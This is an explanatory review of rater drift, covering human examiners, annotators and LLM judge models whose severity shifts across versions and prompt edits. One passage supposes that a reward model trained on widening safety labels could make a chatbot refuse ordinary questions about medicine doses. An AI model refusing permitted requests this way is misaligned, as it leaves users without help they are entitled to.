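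Yeates and colleagues suggest that several influences may act on examiners at once. Fatigue might push scores one way while growing confidence or a better sense of what students can do pushes them the other way. Field data usually show only the net effect.

### Experience

The evidence that experienced raters drift less is weak. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* grouped raters by the number of scoring projects they had worked on, from fewer than four to nine or more. Neither experience nor education predicted accuracy, and current teachers did no better than other raters. However, this analysis tested average accuracy, not whether experienced raters changed less over time.

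Leckie and Baird found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders had similar overall accuracy, and that their accuracy changed in similar ways. Park describes a month-long study of ratings of dramatic performances in which raters' severity changed significantly regardless of their expertise.

In the Bristol data, new markers changed twice as much as experienced ones on the shorter task, but they also started further from the experts' standard. Experience may therefore help raters start closer to that standard without making them steadier afterwards.

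In the 2017 records, performance on a qualifying test predicted later accuracy slightly better. Raters who had made at least one two-point error on the three-point scale while qualifying later gave scores that were on average 0.02 points further from the experts' scores than other raters' scores were. Working an evening shift was associated with a difference of 0.012. Both effects are far too small for a rater's background or test result to replace continued checks.

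### The feedback trial

Hoskens and Wilson wanted to know whether feedback could reduce drift during scoring. They gave information about severity to table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters. The leaders interpreted it and reported to their raters. Hoskens and Wilson planned to compare this arrangement with a control condition.

The planned comparison failed, and the researchers believed this was because of contamination among the table leaders, in which the treatment reaches the control group. If leaders share what they have learned, for example, raters in both conditions may change in the same way, and the difference between the conditions disappears even if feedback works. The raters did move towards the mean, but nobody can tell whether the feedback caused this or they would have converged anyway.

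Park describes an earlier study by Wilson and Case that gave raters feedback on their severity every half day. Significant drift remained, and the benefit varied from rater to rater. Park also reports that Lumley and McNamara still found substantial differences in severity after repeated training sessions for an English test for health professionals.

Supervisors can also cause errors that their whole team shares. Baird and colleagues note that one team in the Golden State data was significantly more severe than the others. They also describe research on English examinations where raters' training group affected their severity, even though the examination board had set the reference marks centrally. A developer testing feedback on its own raters would do better to assign whole teams to each condition and keep their supervisors apart, but would then need many teams to detect a modest effect.

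### Individual drift and final results

A rater can drift noticeably without much effect on final results. When Palermo and colleagues applied their estimates to pupils' scaled scores, the cumulative effect of drift was less than one point. Each scale is between 432 and 582 points wide, according to Measurement Incorporated, the company where all three researchers worked, so the effect was less than a quarter of one percent of the range.

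One reason is that opposite changes cancel out. If 100 raters grade equal shares of the work and their severities shift independently in either direction, typically by 0.5 points, the average will typically shift by 0.05, but if they all become 0.5 points harsher, the average will shift by 0.5. When a single judge model grades every answer, changes can't cancel across raters, because any change in its severity affects the whole set of scores. The small effect in the American tests is therefore poor evidence that a change in a judge model will be harmless.

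Scheduling can spread the effect of drift evenly. Yeates and colleagues point out that every candidate in a clinical examination has a first station and a last one, so drift within the circuit may affect everyone's total about equally. This protection fails if candidates must pass a minimum number of individual stations, or if successive groups go through the circuit on the same day, since the later groups meet examiners whose standards have already changed.

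Small changes in scores matter most near a pass mark. The 1.3-point drift that Yeates and colleagues found with repeated videos could have changed the pass/fail outcome of up to 23.7% of the 1,520 station results in that examination. Coetzee and Monteiro found that drift affected only one candidate's overall result, and that candidate was already near the cut-off on all the other stations. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* reports that Hope and Cameron predicted two failing students would have passed if they had been examined in the morning.

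An average can hide such changes. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* reports that raters did not become consistently harsher or more lenient across grades and subjects, but adjusting for their severity changed pupils' proficiency classifications. A shift of less than one scaled-score point, as in the multi-state programme, probably moves few pupils across a proficiency boundary, but the number depends on how many score close to it.

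### Limits of field records

Most field records do not show why scores changed. Burt and colleagues analysed examinations in which students who had finished could talk to those still waiting. Higher scores on a later day might reflect leaked information, more capable students or more lenient examiners. Yeates and colleagues repeated the same videos, so a change in scores can be attributed to the examiners, but we cannot tell whether they were tired or had revised their expectations.

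A single grade per item also leaves the true quality of the work unknown. In the 2017 American tests, two raters independently scored 15% of responses, and expert-scored responses made up another 5% of the workload. The second ratings could show where raters disagreed, but only the expert scores provided a fixed standard for judging both raters.

Even good reference scores may misrepresent ordinary marking. Baird and colleagues describe research in which supervisors disagreed less with a marker when they could see the original mark, so their checks may understate errors. The English markers in 2008 knew that the marking agency was monitoring them and that they could lose their jobs over poor results. The Bristol analysis had only their marks from these checks, and they may have been less careful in live marking.

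## Experiments and repeat ratings: why people's standards move

Researchers can rarely tell from examination records why raters' standards change. To find out, they can have raters judge the same item twice or control what the raters see beforehand.

### The same research idea, rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained six ideas generated by a language model and one control idea from a published paper close to the researcher's field. The control idea was the same in both surveys, and the researchers did not know it would return. They scored every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10.

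The control idea's overall mark rose by an average of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis under several rules for excluding outliers and found a rise of 0.31 to 0.48 points each time, but it was significant only under some of the rules.

There is much firmer evidence that individual researchers' marks were unstable. The test–retest reliability of the overall mark was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same mark twice. Changes in individual marks had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and many marks fell. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's mark would have to move by about 4.4 points, almost half the scale, before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. Researchers applied some criteria more consistently than others. On a measure of agreement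 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, originality scored 0.60 and clarity only 0.28.

The researchers' priorities seemed to change less than their marks. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight criteria contributed to the overall mark, and found no significant change in any of these weights between surveys. This is reassuring for preference labels, because a constant change in severity cancels out when two items are compared. However, the surveys were only three weeks apart, and a study of this size could miss a modest change in one weight.

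#### The correction for drift

Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues fitted a language-model evaluator to the first round of human ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Without the control idea, a developer would probably have concluded that the fitting had worked.

Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29, but ratings of the control idea rose by more. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the control idea from the same researcher's change on the AI ideas, which gave a difference of −0.156, with an interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

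They conclude that the apparent gain disappeared. But the interval includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29, so the data are compatible with no improvement and with the full original gain. Much of this uncertainty comes from the correction, which depends on one control idea per person. The interval for the control idea's change is almost as wide as the one for the corrected result.

The two sets of AI ideas also overlapped, with nearly three of the six ideas appearing in both surveys on average. When Zhang and colleagues left out the shared ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was again not significant. The correction assumes that a researcher's standard shifts equally for all ideas, which may be wrong here because the researchers rated the human-written control ideas much higher than the AI ideas.

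It's unclear why the control idea's mark rose, if it really did. Familiarity with the survey may be the reason. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a separate group of 24 people rate all seven ideas twice. Their marks rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51, so repetition alone probably adds little, although this interval also contains 0.44. The number of days between surveys, the time of day and the control idea's position in the survey didn't predict its mark either. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that reading AI ideas may have changed the baseline against which people judged the human one.

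### Concepts that widen as cases become rare

People can start to apply a category more broadly when examples of it become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Judgements of threatening faces and unethical requests changed in the same way, and the effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist it.

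*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* describes a similar experiment with a more abstract category. As identifiable symptoms of mental illness became less common among the cases, participants began to count symptoms they had previously excluded. The effects were small.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the classic low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for rare targets miss a larger share of them, usually raise fewer false alarms, and give up sooner. The effect matters in breast-cancer screening, where cancer might be present in 0.5% of images.

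Feedback helps determine which effect occurs. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites experiments by Lyu and colleagues, who found that people widened the category when they received no feedback and narrowed it when they were told after each judgement whether they were right.

#### What rarity could do to safety labels

None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying their results to AI grading is an inference. If safety training works, raters who label the outputs see fewer violations each month. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. Violations may be similarly rare for raters checking a well-trained chatbot on ordinary traffic.

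Suppose raters check 1,000 answers before safety training and 1,000 afterwards. Training cuts clear violations from 200 to 20, while borderline answers stay at 200. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Clear violations flagged | Borderline answers flagged | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| After, same standard | 20 of 20 | 50 of 200 | 7% |
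| After, wider category | 20 of 20 | 120 of 200 | 14% |
| After, narrower category | 14 of 20 | 10 of 200 | 2.4% |

With a steady standard, the reported rate would fall by 18 points. If the raters' idea of a violation widens, the rate falls by only 11 points, and the developer underestimates the progress. If their idea narrows, the rate falls by almost 23 points, and the raters fail to flag six clear violations. Narrowing is the more dangerous error for a published safety score because it makes the model look safer than it is.

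A wider category could do more harm in training. The reward model would learn to penalise borderline answers that raters used to accept, and the policy would produce fewer of them. Raters might then start to see the mildest remaining answers as violations, so the policy could become steadily more cautious without anyone deciding that it should. A chatbot trained this way might refuse ordinary questions about medicine doses.

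The direction of drift probably depends on how the developer organises the work. Raters who judge one ambiguous answer at a time and never learn the correct label work under much the same conditions as Levari's participants. Raters who get immediate feedback, or who must find one bad action in a long record of an agent's work, may be more likely to miss violations.

A developer could reduce either effect by adding known violations to each batch to keep the share of violations about the same. The antithesis study, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, took a similar precaution. It kept some phrases from 2019 papers in its second batch because the mix could affect how readily annotators used the label. Those phrases were expected to annoy readers less than phrases from 2026 papers.

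### Contrast with the preceding item

Examiners may mark an average performance too low just after seeing an excellent one, and too high just after seeing a poor one. Yeates and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments on this contrast effect, in which examiners assessed doctors' consultation skills. The typical effect was moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations. The preceding performances accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 18% for the examiners' general severity or leniency. The effect also appeared in examiners' descriptions of the performances, and they seemed unaware of it.

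Yeates and colleagues then looked for a contrast effect in the medical exam where scores for identical videos had drifted. Examiners who saw a given video after stronger performances gave it a mean score of 19.5, while those who saw it after weaker ones gave it 18.9. A contrast effect would have made scores lower after stronger performances, and the difference was well within chance.

The study's conditions may explain why it found no contrast effect. On a scale from 6 to 27, the preceding performances differed from the videos by only 3 to 4 points on average, which may be too little to produce a contrast. The examiners also had detailed prompts for each task and already knew the correct diagnosis, whereas examiners in the earlier experiments had to work it out while judging the doctor. Zhang and colleagues also found no contrast effect within a survey, as the quality of the ideas just before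 the control idea did not predict its mark.

If contrast affects people who grade AI outputs, their standards would drift whenever the policy improves. An answer that gets a 7 among January's weak answers might get a 6 among June's strong ones. The mean score would then rise by less than the quality of the answers. Shuffling the June answers would stop the effect from favouring any one of them, but wouldn't remove it, because nearly every answer would still follow a strong one. Rescoring some of January's answers among June's would reveal the shift in standards.

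### Decline within a session

Standards can also slip over a single sitting. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for this in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as ships and frogs. For 18 workers, accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on the last 100 images than on the first 100. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so image difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

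These 18 people are 0.7% of the workers. If everyone had kept a constant accuracy of 95%, roughly the average, chance alone would have produced one or two falls of this size. Less accurate workers' scores vary more, so chance may account for a few more of the falls. Because Mou and colleagues selected workers whose accuracy fell sharply, their count doesn't show whether the average worker became less accurate.

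Quality checks missed many of these cases. Each session included ten attention checks, and nine of the 18 workers passed enough of them to meet the dataset's threshold.

The individual records also suggest that fatigue is only one explanation. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, which could reflect fatigue or boredom. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% somewhere between the 100th and 120th image and then returned to its earlier level, which looks more like a temporary lapse than growing fatigue.

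Ratings may suffer more on harder tasks than sorting frogs from ships. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy cases. Specificity alone can't show whether the radiologists became worse at telling healthy from diseased tissue or readier to call a scan suspicious. In safety labelling, either change would lead raters to flag more harmless answers.

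An analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists compared each preliminary report with the final version that a senior colleague had reviewed. The two versions generally matched less well as the working day went on, with some recovery around midday that was weaker towards the end of the week. Comparing only Monday's average with Friday's would miss the changes within each day.

None of this evidence tests the rater-state hypothesis, which predicts that strain changes what raters prefer.

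### Repeat labels for text and preferences

The clearest evidence on text comes from asking people to label the same item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) did this with hate speech and found that annotators agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less often than annotation projects usually assume. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people's judgements vary more on difficult tasks.

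In the antithesis study, the two annotators each labelled 80 phrases a second time, with the repeats unmarked and mixed in with new items. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Only seven of the first annotator's labels changed to or from "annoying", three in one direction and four in the other. This looks like noise rather than a shift in standard.

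However, each repeat appeared in the same batch as the original item, so the repeats could reveal drift within a batch but not between batches. The annotator who gave the same label on 84% of repeats also nearly doubled their rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers between batches.

Two annotators' rates of "annoying" labels moved in opposite directions when they labelled a later set of phrases from other 2026 papers. The first annotator's rate had been about 11.5% in both earlier batches and rose to 17.9%, while the other annotator's rate fell from 10.0% in the second batch to 5.0%. The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the construction. The new phrases may account for some of the change, but both people labelled the same ones, so the phrases alone can't easily explain the opposite shifts.

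#### Inconsistent preference annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets of human judgements about AI, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared ratings that the same person had given to pairs of very similar items on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

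In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same answer from the same model more than once. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of these cases to be non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no real opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

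These 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which questions people could reasonably have opinions about.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so it tests sensitivity to wording. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and a differently worded version of the same request at 0. Such instability can look like drift if prompt wording changes from month to month.

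The less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, rating prompts as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will rarely have two ratings 15 points apart, so part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings may come from how people use the scale.

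If the link is real, a dataset's standard could change even if no annotator's standard did. Suppose the less consistent group supplies half of the ratings in January and 70% in June, perhaps because the developer hired a new vendor. With a gap of 13.2 points between the groups, the average harm rating would fall by about 2.6 points. The developer would have trouble identifying such annotators in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

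### Criteria drift: learning a standard or fitting it to the outputs

People who write a rubric often change it once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They studied nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of language-model outputs. The user writes criteria or accepts suggested ones, then marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen generates several checks for each criterion and selects those that agree best with the user's marks.

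The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and participants sometimes went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before judging any outputs.

One interpretation is that people learn what they want by grading. A developer might not think to require a warning about taking paracetamol twice until an answer leaves it out. The later criteria would then be better than the early ones, and the developer should regrade the early outputs with the final rubric. A labelling project that never revises old labels would mix the grader's first attempts with their more considered judgements.

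The other interpretation is that people fit their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. If the first 40 answers ramble, a grader may add a rule about length that they would not have thought of with a different sample. Later criteria would then be no better than early ones and would change again when the policy started making different mistakes.

Shankar and colleagues' observations support both interpretations. Grading helped practitioners define their criteria, but some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs the practitioners had seen.

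In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), domain experts, lay users and five language models wrote evaluation criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing an answer. The criteria from all three groups changed and converged on features of the answer. Fitting the criteria to the answer would produce this convergence, but so could learning, because an answer can reveal a requirement that nobody had thought of.

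Experts added criteria when they saw errors in the answers, and lay users added them when they saw gaps, as one would expect if they were learning. The language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone to write criteria may reinforce errors in the outputs and fit the criteria to flawed answers.

An experiment could separate the two interpretations by randomly assigning graders to different samples of outputs for the same task. One group might see answers from an early checkpoint and the other answers from a late one. Both groups would revise their criteria until the criteria stopped changing, then grade the same new answers. If people learn what they want, the two groups should end up with similar criteria and agree more on the new answers than they would have using their first drafts of the criteria. If people fit their criteria to the sample, the two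 groups' criteria should differ in ways that reflect what each group saw.

The groups could then swap samples. Criteria that people had learned should need few further changes, whereas criteria fitted to the first sample should start to change again. Because both groups might agree on the same irrelevant rule, the experiment would also need an outside measure of quality, such as whether people who read the answers about paracetamol can work out a safe dose.

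## Audits of judge models: the same work scored by different versions

Researchers can test a judge model for drift more directly than they can test a person. They can have the old and new versions score the same work under the same rubric, and neither version has access to the other's scores. Any systematic difference between the two sets of scores then comes from the version change.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

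The audit that Sunkavalli released in August 2026 used the twelve judges to score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were the Brazilian practice essays, written in Portuguese for the national secondary-school exam ENEM, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored every essay. Each judge scored each essay three times, except that the judge its provider withdrew has no English scores. Sunkavalli pre-registered his hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The 110,571 calls to the models cost about $460.

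On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than the human reference, scoring 30 points above it on the 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, scoring 189 points below the reference. The two judges were 219 points apart, yet their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53. A constant difference between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation.

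On each of the four English essay tasks, the two trained human raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judge models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters' did.

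A judge's severity also depends on the rubric's wording and on the essays. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges kept almost the same order from lenient to strict in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). Compared with human raters, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four English tasks, while a third task showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. A developer therefore can't assume that subtracting the same number will correct a judge's scores for every rubric and set of essays.

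### Five version changes

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a positive change in the average score means the newer model was more lenient. The last column uses weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Version change | Change in average score | Change in agreement with humans (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
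| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance could explain. They went in different directions, even within one family of models. Sonnet became more lenient with one version change and much harsher with the next. A school that scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well.

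Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a new version shifts severity but leaves agreement with humans practically unchanged. But no pair met his criterion for unchanged agreement, and agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs.

This null result depends on how one measures agreement. Weighted kappa falls when a judge's scores as a group move away from the human scores, so it partly measures severity. Correlations with human scores changed by about 0.03 or less in every pair. Sonnet's rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, when its scores fell by 133 points, so a developer who tracks only correlation could miss a large shift.

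The audit also did not show that severity changes which judge looks best. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, well below the 0.107 he required to rule out chance. The test could therefore have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11.

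All twelve judges ran on one serving platform, Amazon Bedrock, and a limit of 100 tokens per reply kept them from reasoning at length before scoring. The human reference for the Portuguese essays is also weak, because it comes from essay-correction websites that published one set of scores per essay and no information about the raters. This weakens the agreement figures and any claim that a judge is harsher than a human standard. It does not affect the shifts between versions, because the reference cancels out when the old version's average is subtracted from the new one's.

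### Changes in the order of the work

Sunkavalli's ranking test compared judges with one another, so it doesn't show whether a new version of a judge ranks the essays in the same order as the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on machine-learning research proposals. They used open-weight models, which let them fix the exact weights of each version. Three pairs of versions scored the same 220 to 300 proposals.

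| Version change | Shift in average (standard deviations) | Rank correlation between versions | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher (within chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this reordering is noise, since a judge also changes its ranking when it scores the same proposals twice. Zhang and Yang measured this noise with a second scoring pass. Changing the judge's version replaced more of the top group than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

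Gemma's average shift was small, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A developer who looked only at the average might have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The failure was in converting its judgement into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version distinguished normally between better and worse work on 48 code-review items. Passing a test on one kind of work therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable on another.

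Zhang and Yang tested whether the newer versions scored differently because they knew more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and irrelevant notes in the same format narrowed it at least as much.

Zhang and Yang also found that GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the pool of proposals. But the newer model was more lenient in their Qwen comparison and in two of Sunkavalli's five pairs, so a developer can't assume that newer judges are stricter.

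A version change can produce a better grader even when it makes old and new scores incomparable. On a small set of proposals that Zhang and Yang selected as clearly sound or clearly flawed, the new Qwen and Gemma versions separated the two groups much better than the old versions did.

### Which upgrades helped

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined whether upgrades make judge models more accurate. One upgrade path consisted of four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the other of four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The study tested the judges on four datasets with human or reference labels.

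On the Qwen3 path, only the smallest upgrade, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, produced a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, and also improved accuracy on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. It made no reliable difference on the third set, PandaLM, where the largest Qwen3 model scored 77% and the smallest 78%. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases, and none of these changes was significant.

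Two versions of a judge model can have the same accuracy and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of comparisons but they err on different ones, they could disagree on as many as 30%. The MiniMax results show that gains and losses roughly balanced, so they are weak evidence that a developer could swap one release for another without changing individual labels.

More accurate judges were less biased, but some bias remained. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32% of the time, and the MiniMax releases did so 12% to 15% of the time. More accurate judges were also less swayed by meaningless padding, with a measure of this bias falling from 0.547 to about 0.13. An upgrade can therefore change what a judge rewards even if the developer wanted only better accuracy. If the new judge favours padded answers less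 than the old one did, the policy's reward for length falls when the developer switches judges.

### Edits to the judge prompt

Developers often edit a judge's prompt without treating the result as a new grader. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026, presented at ICLR), Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. Under the first version, the judge ruled that every output lacked the required structure, and under the other two it ruled that none did. The example shows that a prompt edit can reverse a result, but eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens.

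*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the judge's instructions. One version, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, lowered the overall score by 4.09 points. The share of prompts with a different outcome was 28.2 percentage points higher than when the researchers reran the judge with unchanged instructions.

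Smaller edits, such as rewording a judge's instructions, can also change its judgments. *JudgeSense* (2026) covers 25 judges and 880 items, with two equivalent but differently worded instructions for each item. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for each judge's disagreement with itself under an identical prompt. On two of the tasks, the effect exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance.

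The format of the rubric can also change how severely a judge scores. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate scores, severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. The essays and the models were the same, so a developer who simplified a rubric this way could mistake the shift for a change in the students' work.

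A deliberate change to the rubric may also fail to change a judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, the medical benchmark, in which researchers reversed the meaning of a grading criterion and left the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, unchanged scores after a developer tightens a rubric do not show that the policy already meets the new standard.

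### Hosted models over weeks and months

A provider can also change a hosted model without the developer doing anything. *Changing Tunes* (ICML 2026) tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, asking them the same 200 questions on twelve political topics each week. The answers moved slightly to the right and hedged more over time, and the shifts often coincided with new releases. This is evidence that the output of hosted models changes over months, but the study did not test grading. A model's political answers could change without its strictness as a judge of essays changing, or vice versa.

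*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) examined a task closer to grading. Five chatbot configurations scored the same 55 items twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Forty of the items were real actions by American presidents, which the chatbots scored from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country.

Gradual drift was small. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points on the presidential actions, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than that, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the items each day. For every chatbot except Mistral, increasing the gap between runs from one day to 25 added only 0.06 to 0.14 points.

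Abrupt changes had larger effects. From the day Mistral's interface changed until the end of the month, the average distance of its scores from zero was 2.50, down from 3.20. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in mid-September. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14% of presidential actions as zero on those days, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. Its scores returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev could not identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 5 gave proposed reforms lower scores on the six days when it reported a later cut-off date for its training data.

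A developer who compared only the first and last days of the month would have caught the Mistral change and missed both Claude episodes. However, Vasilyev used consumer chat interfaces, where providers add instructions and tools such as web search. Developers usually call judge models through an API and can often choose a dated version, so their judges may change less often.

### Separating drift from run-to-run noise

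Judge models can give different verdicts on the same work within minutes, and a careless auditor can mistake this for drift. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. On about half of the tasks only 3% differed, but on one task more than half did.

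If a judge gives the less common of its two verdicts on an item 20% of the time, two independent runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A developer who ran the old and new versions once each would therefore see different verdicts on about a third of such items, even if the versions were identical.

Much of this noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Setting it to zero cut Yagubyan's average from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The remaining variation probably comes from how the provider's computers batch and round their calculations. Yagubyan tested two models from one provider. The test used answers of similar quality, so these figures probably overstate the noise on easier comparisons.

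*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found a similar pattern in numerical scores. Five models each scored answers from a company chatbot ten times for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores varied most. At temperature zero, the variation nearly disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly fell for the two Claude models. Average scores barely changed with temperature, which suggests that temperature mostly affects noise rather than severity. Sunkavalli likewise found that changing the temperature from 0.7 to zero moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

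To separate drift from noise, a developer can run each version at least twice on the same items. If the old and new versions differ from each other much more than each differs from itself, noise alone can't explain the gap. An overall score can settle this question long before individual verdicts do. When the researchers behind *Behind Aggregate Scores* reran the default instructions at temperature zero, the overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. In Sunkavalli's audit, one call had a typical noise of about 43 points. Averaged over 977 essays with three calls each, this shrinks to less than one point, so even the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions is far too large to be noise. (He also tested how few essays a routine check would need to catch these shifts.)

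### Why averaging repeated calls leaves the bias

Averaging k calls shrinks a judge's noise by a factor of √k but leaves its severity, s, in place. If the noise in one call has standard deviation σ, the typical error of the average is therefore

√(s² + σ²/k)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays an average of 189 points below the human reference. With the panel's average noise of 43 points, the typical error is 194 points for one call and 189.5 for the average of ten. Averaging more calls cannot bring the error below 189. This calculation assumes the human reference is correct and ignores disagreements about particular essays, which made the actual error larger.

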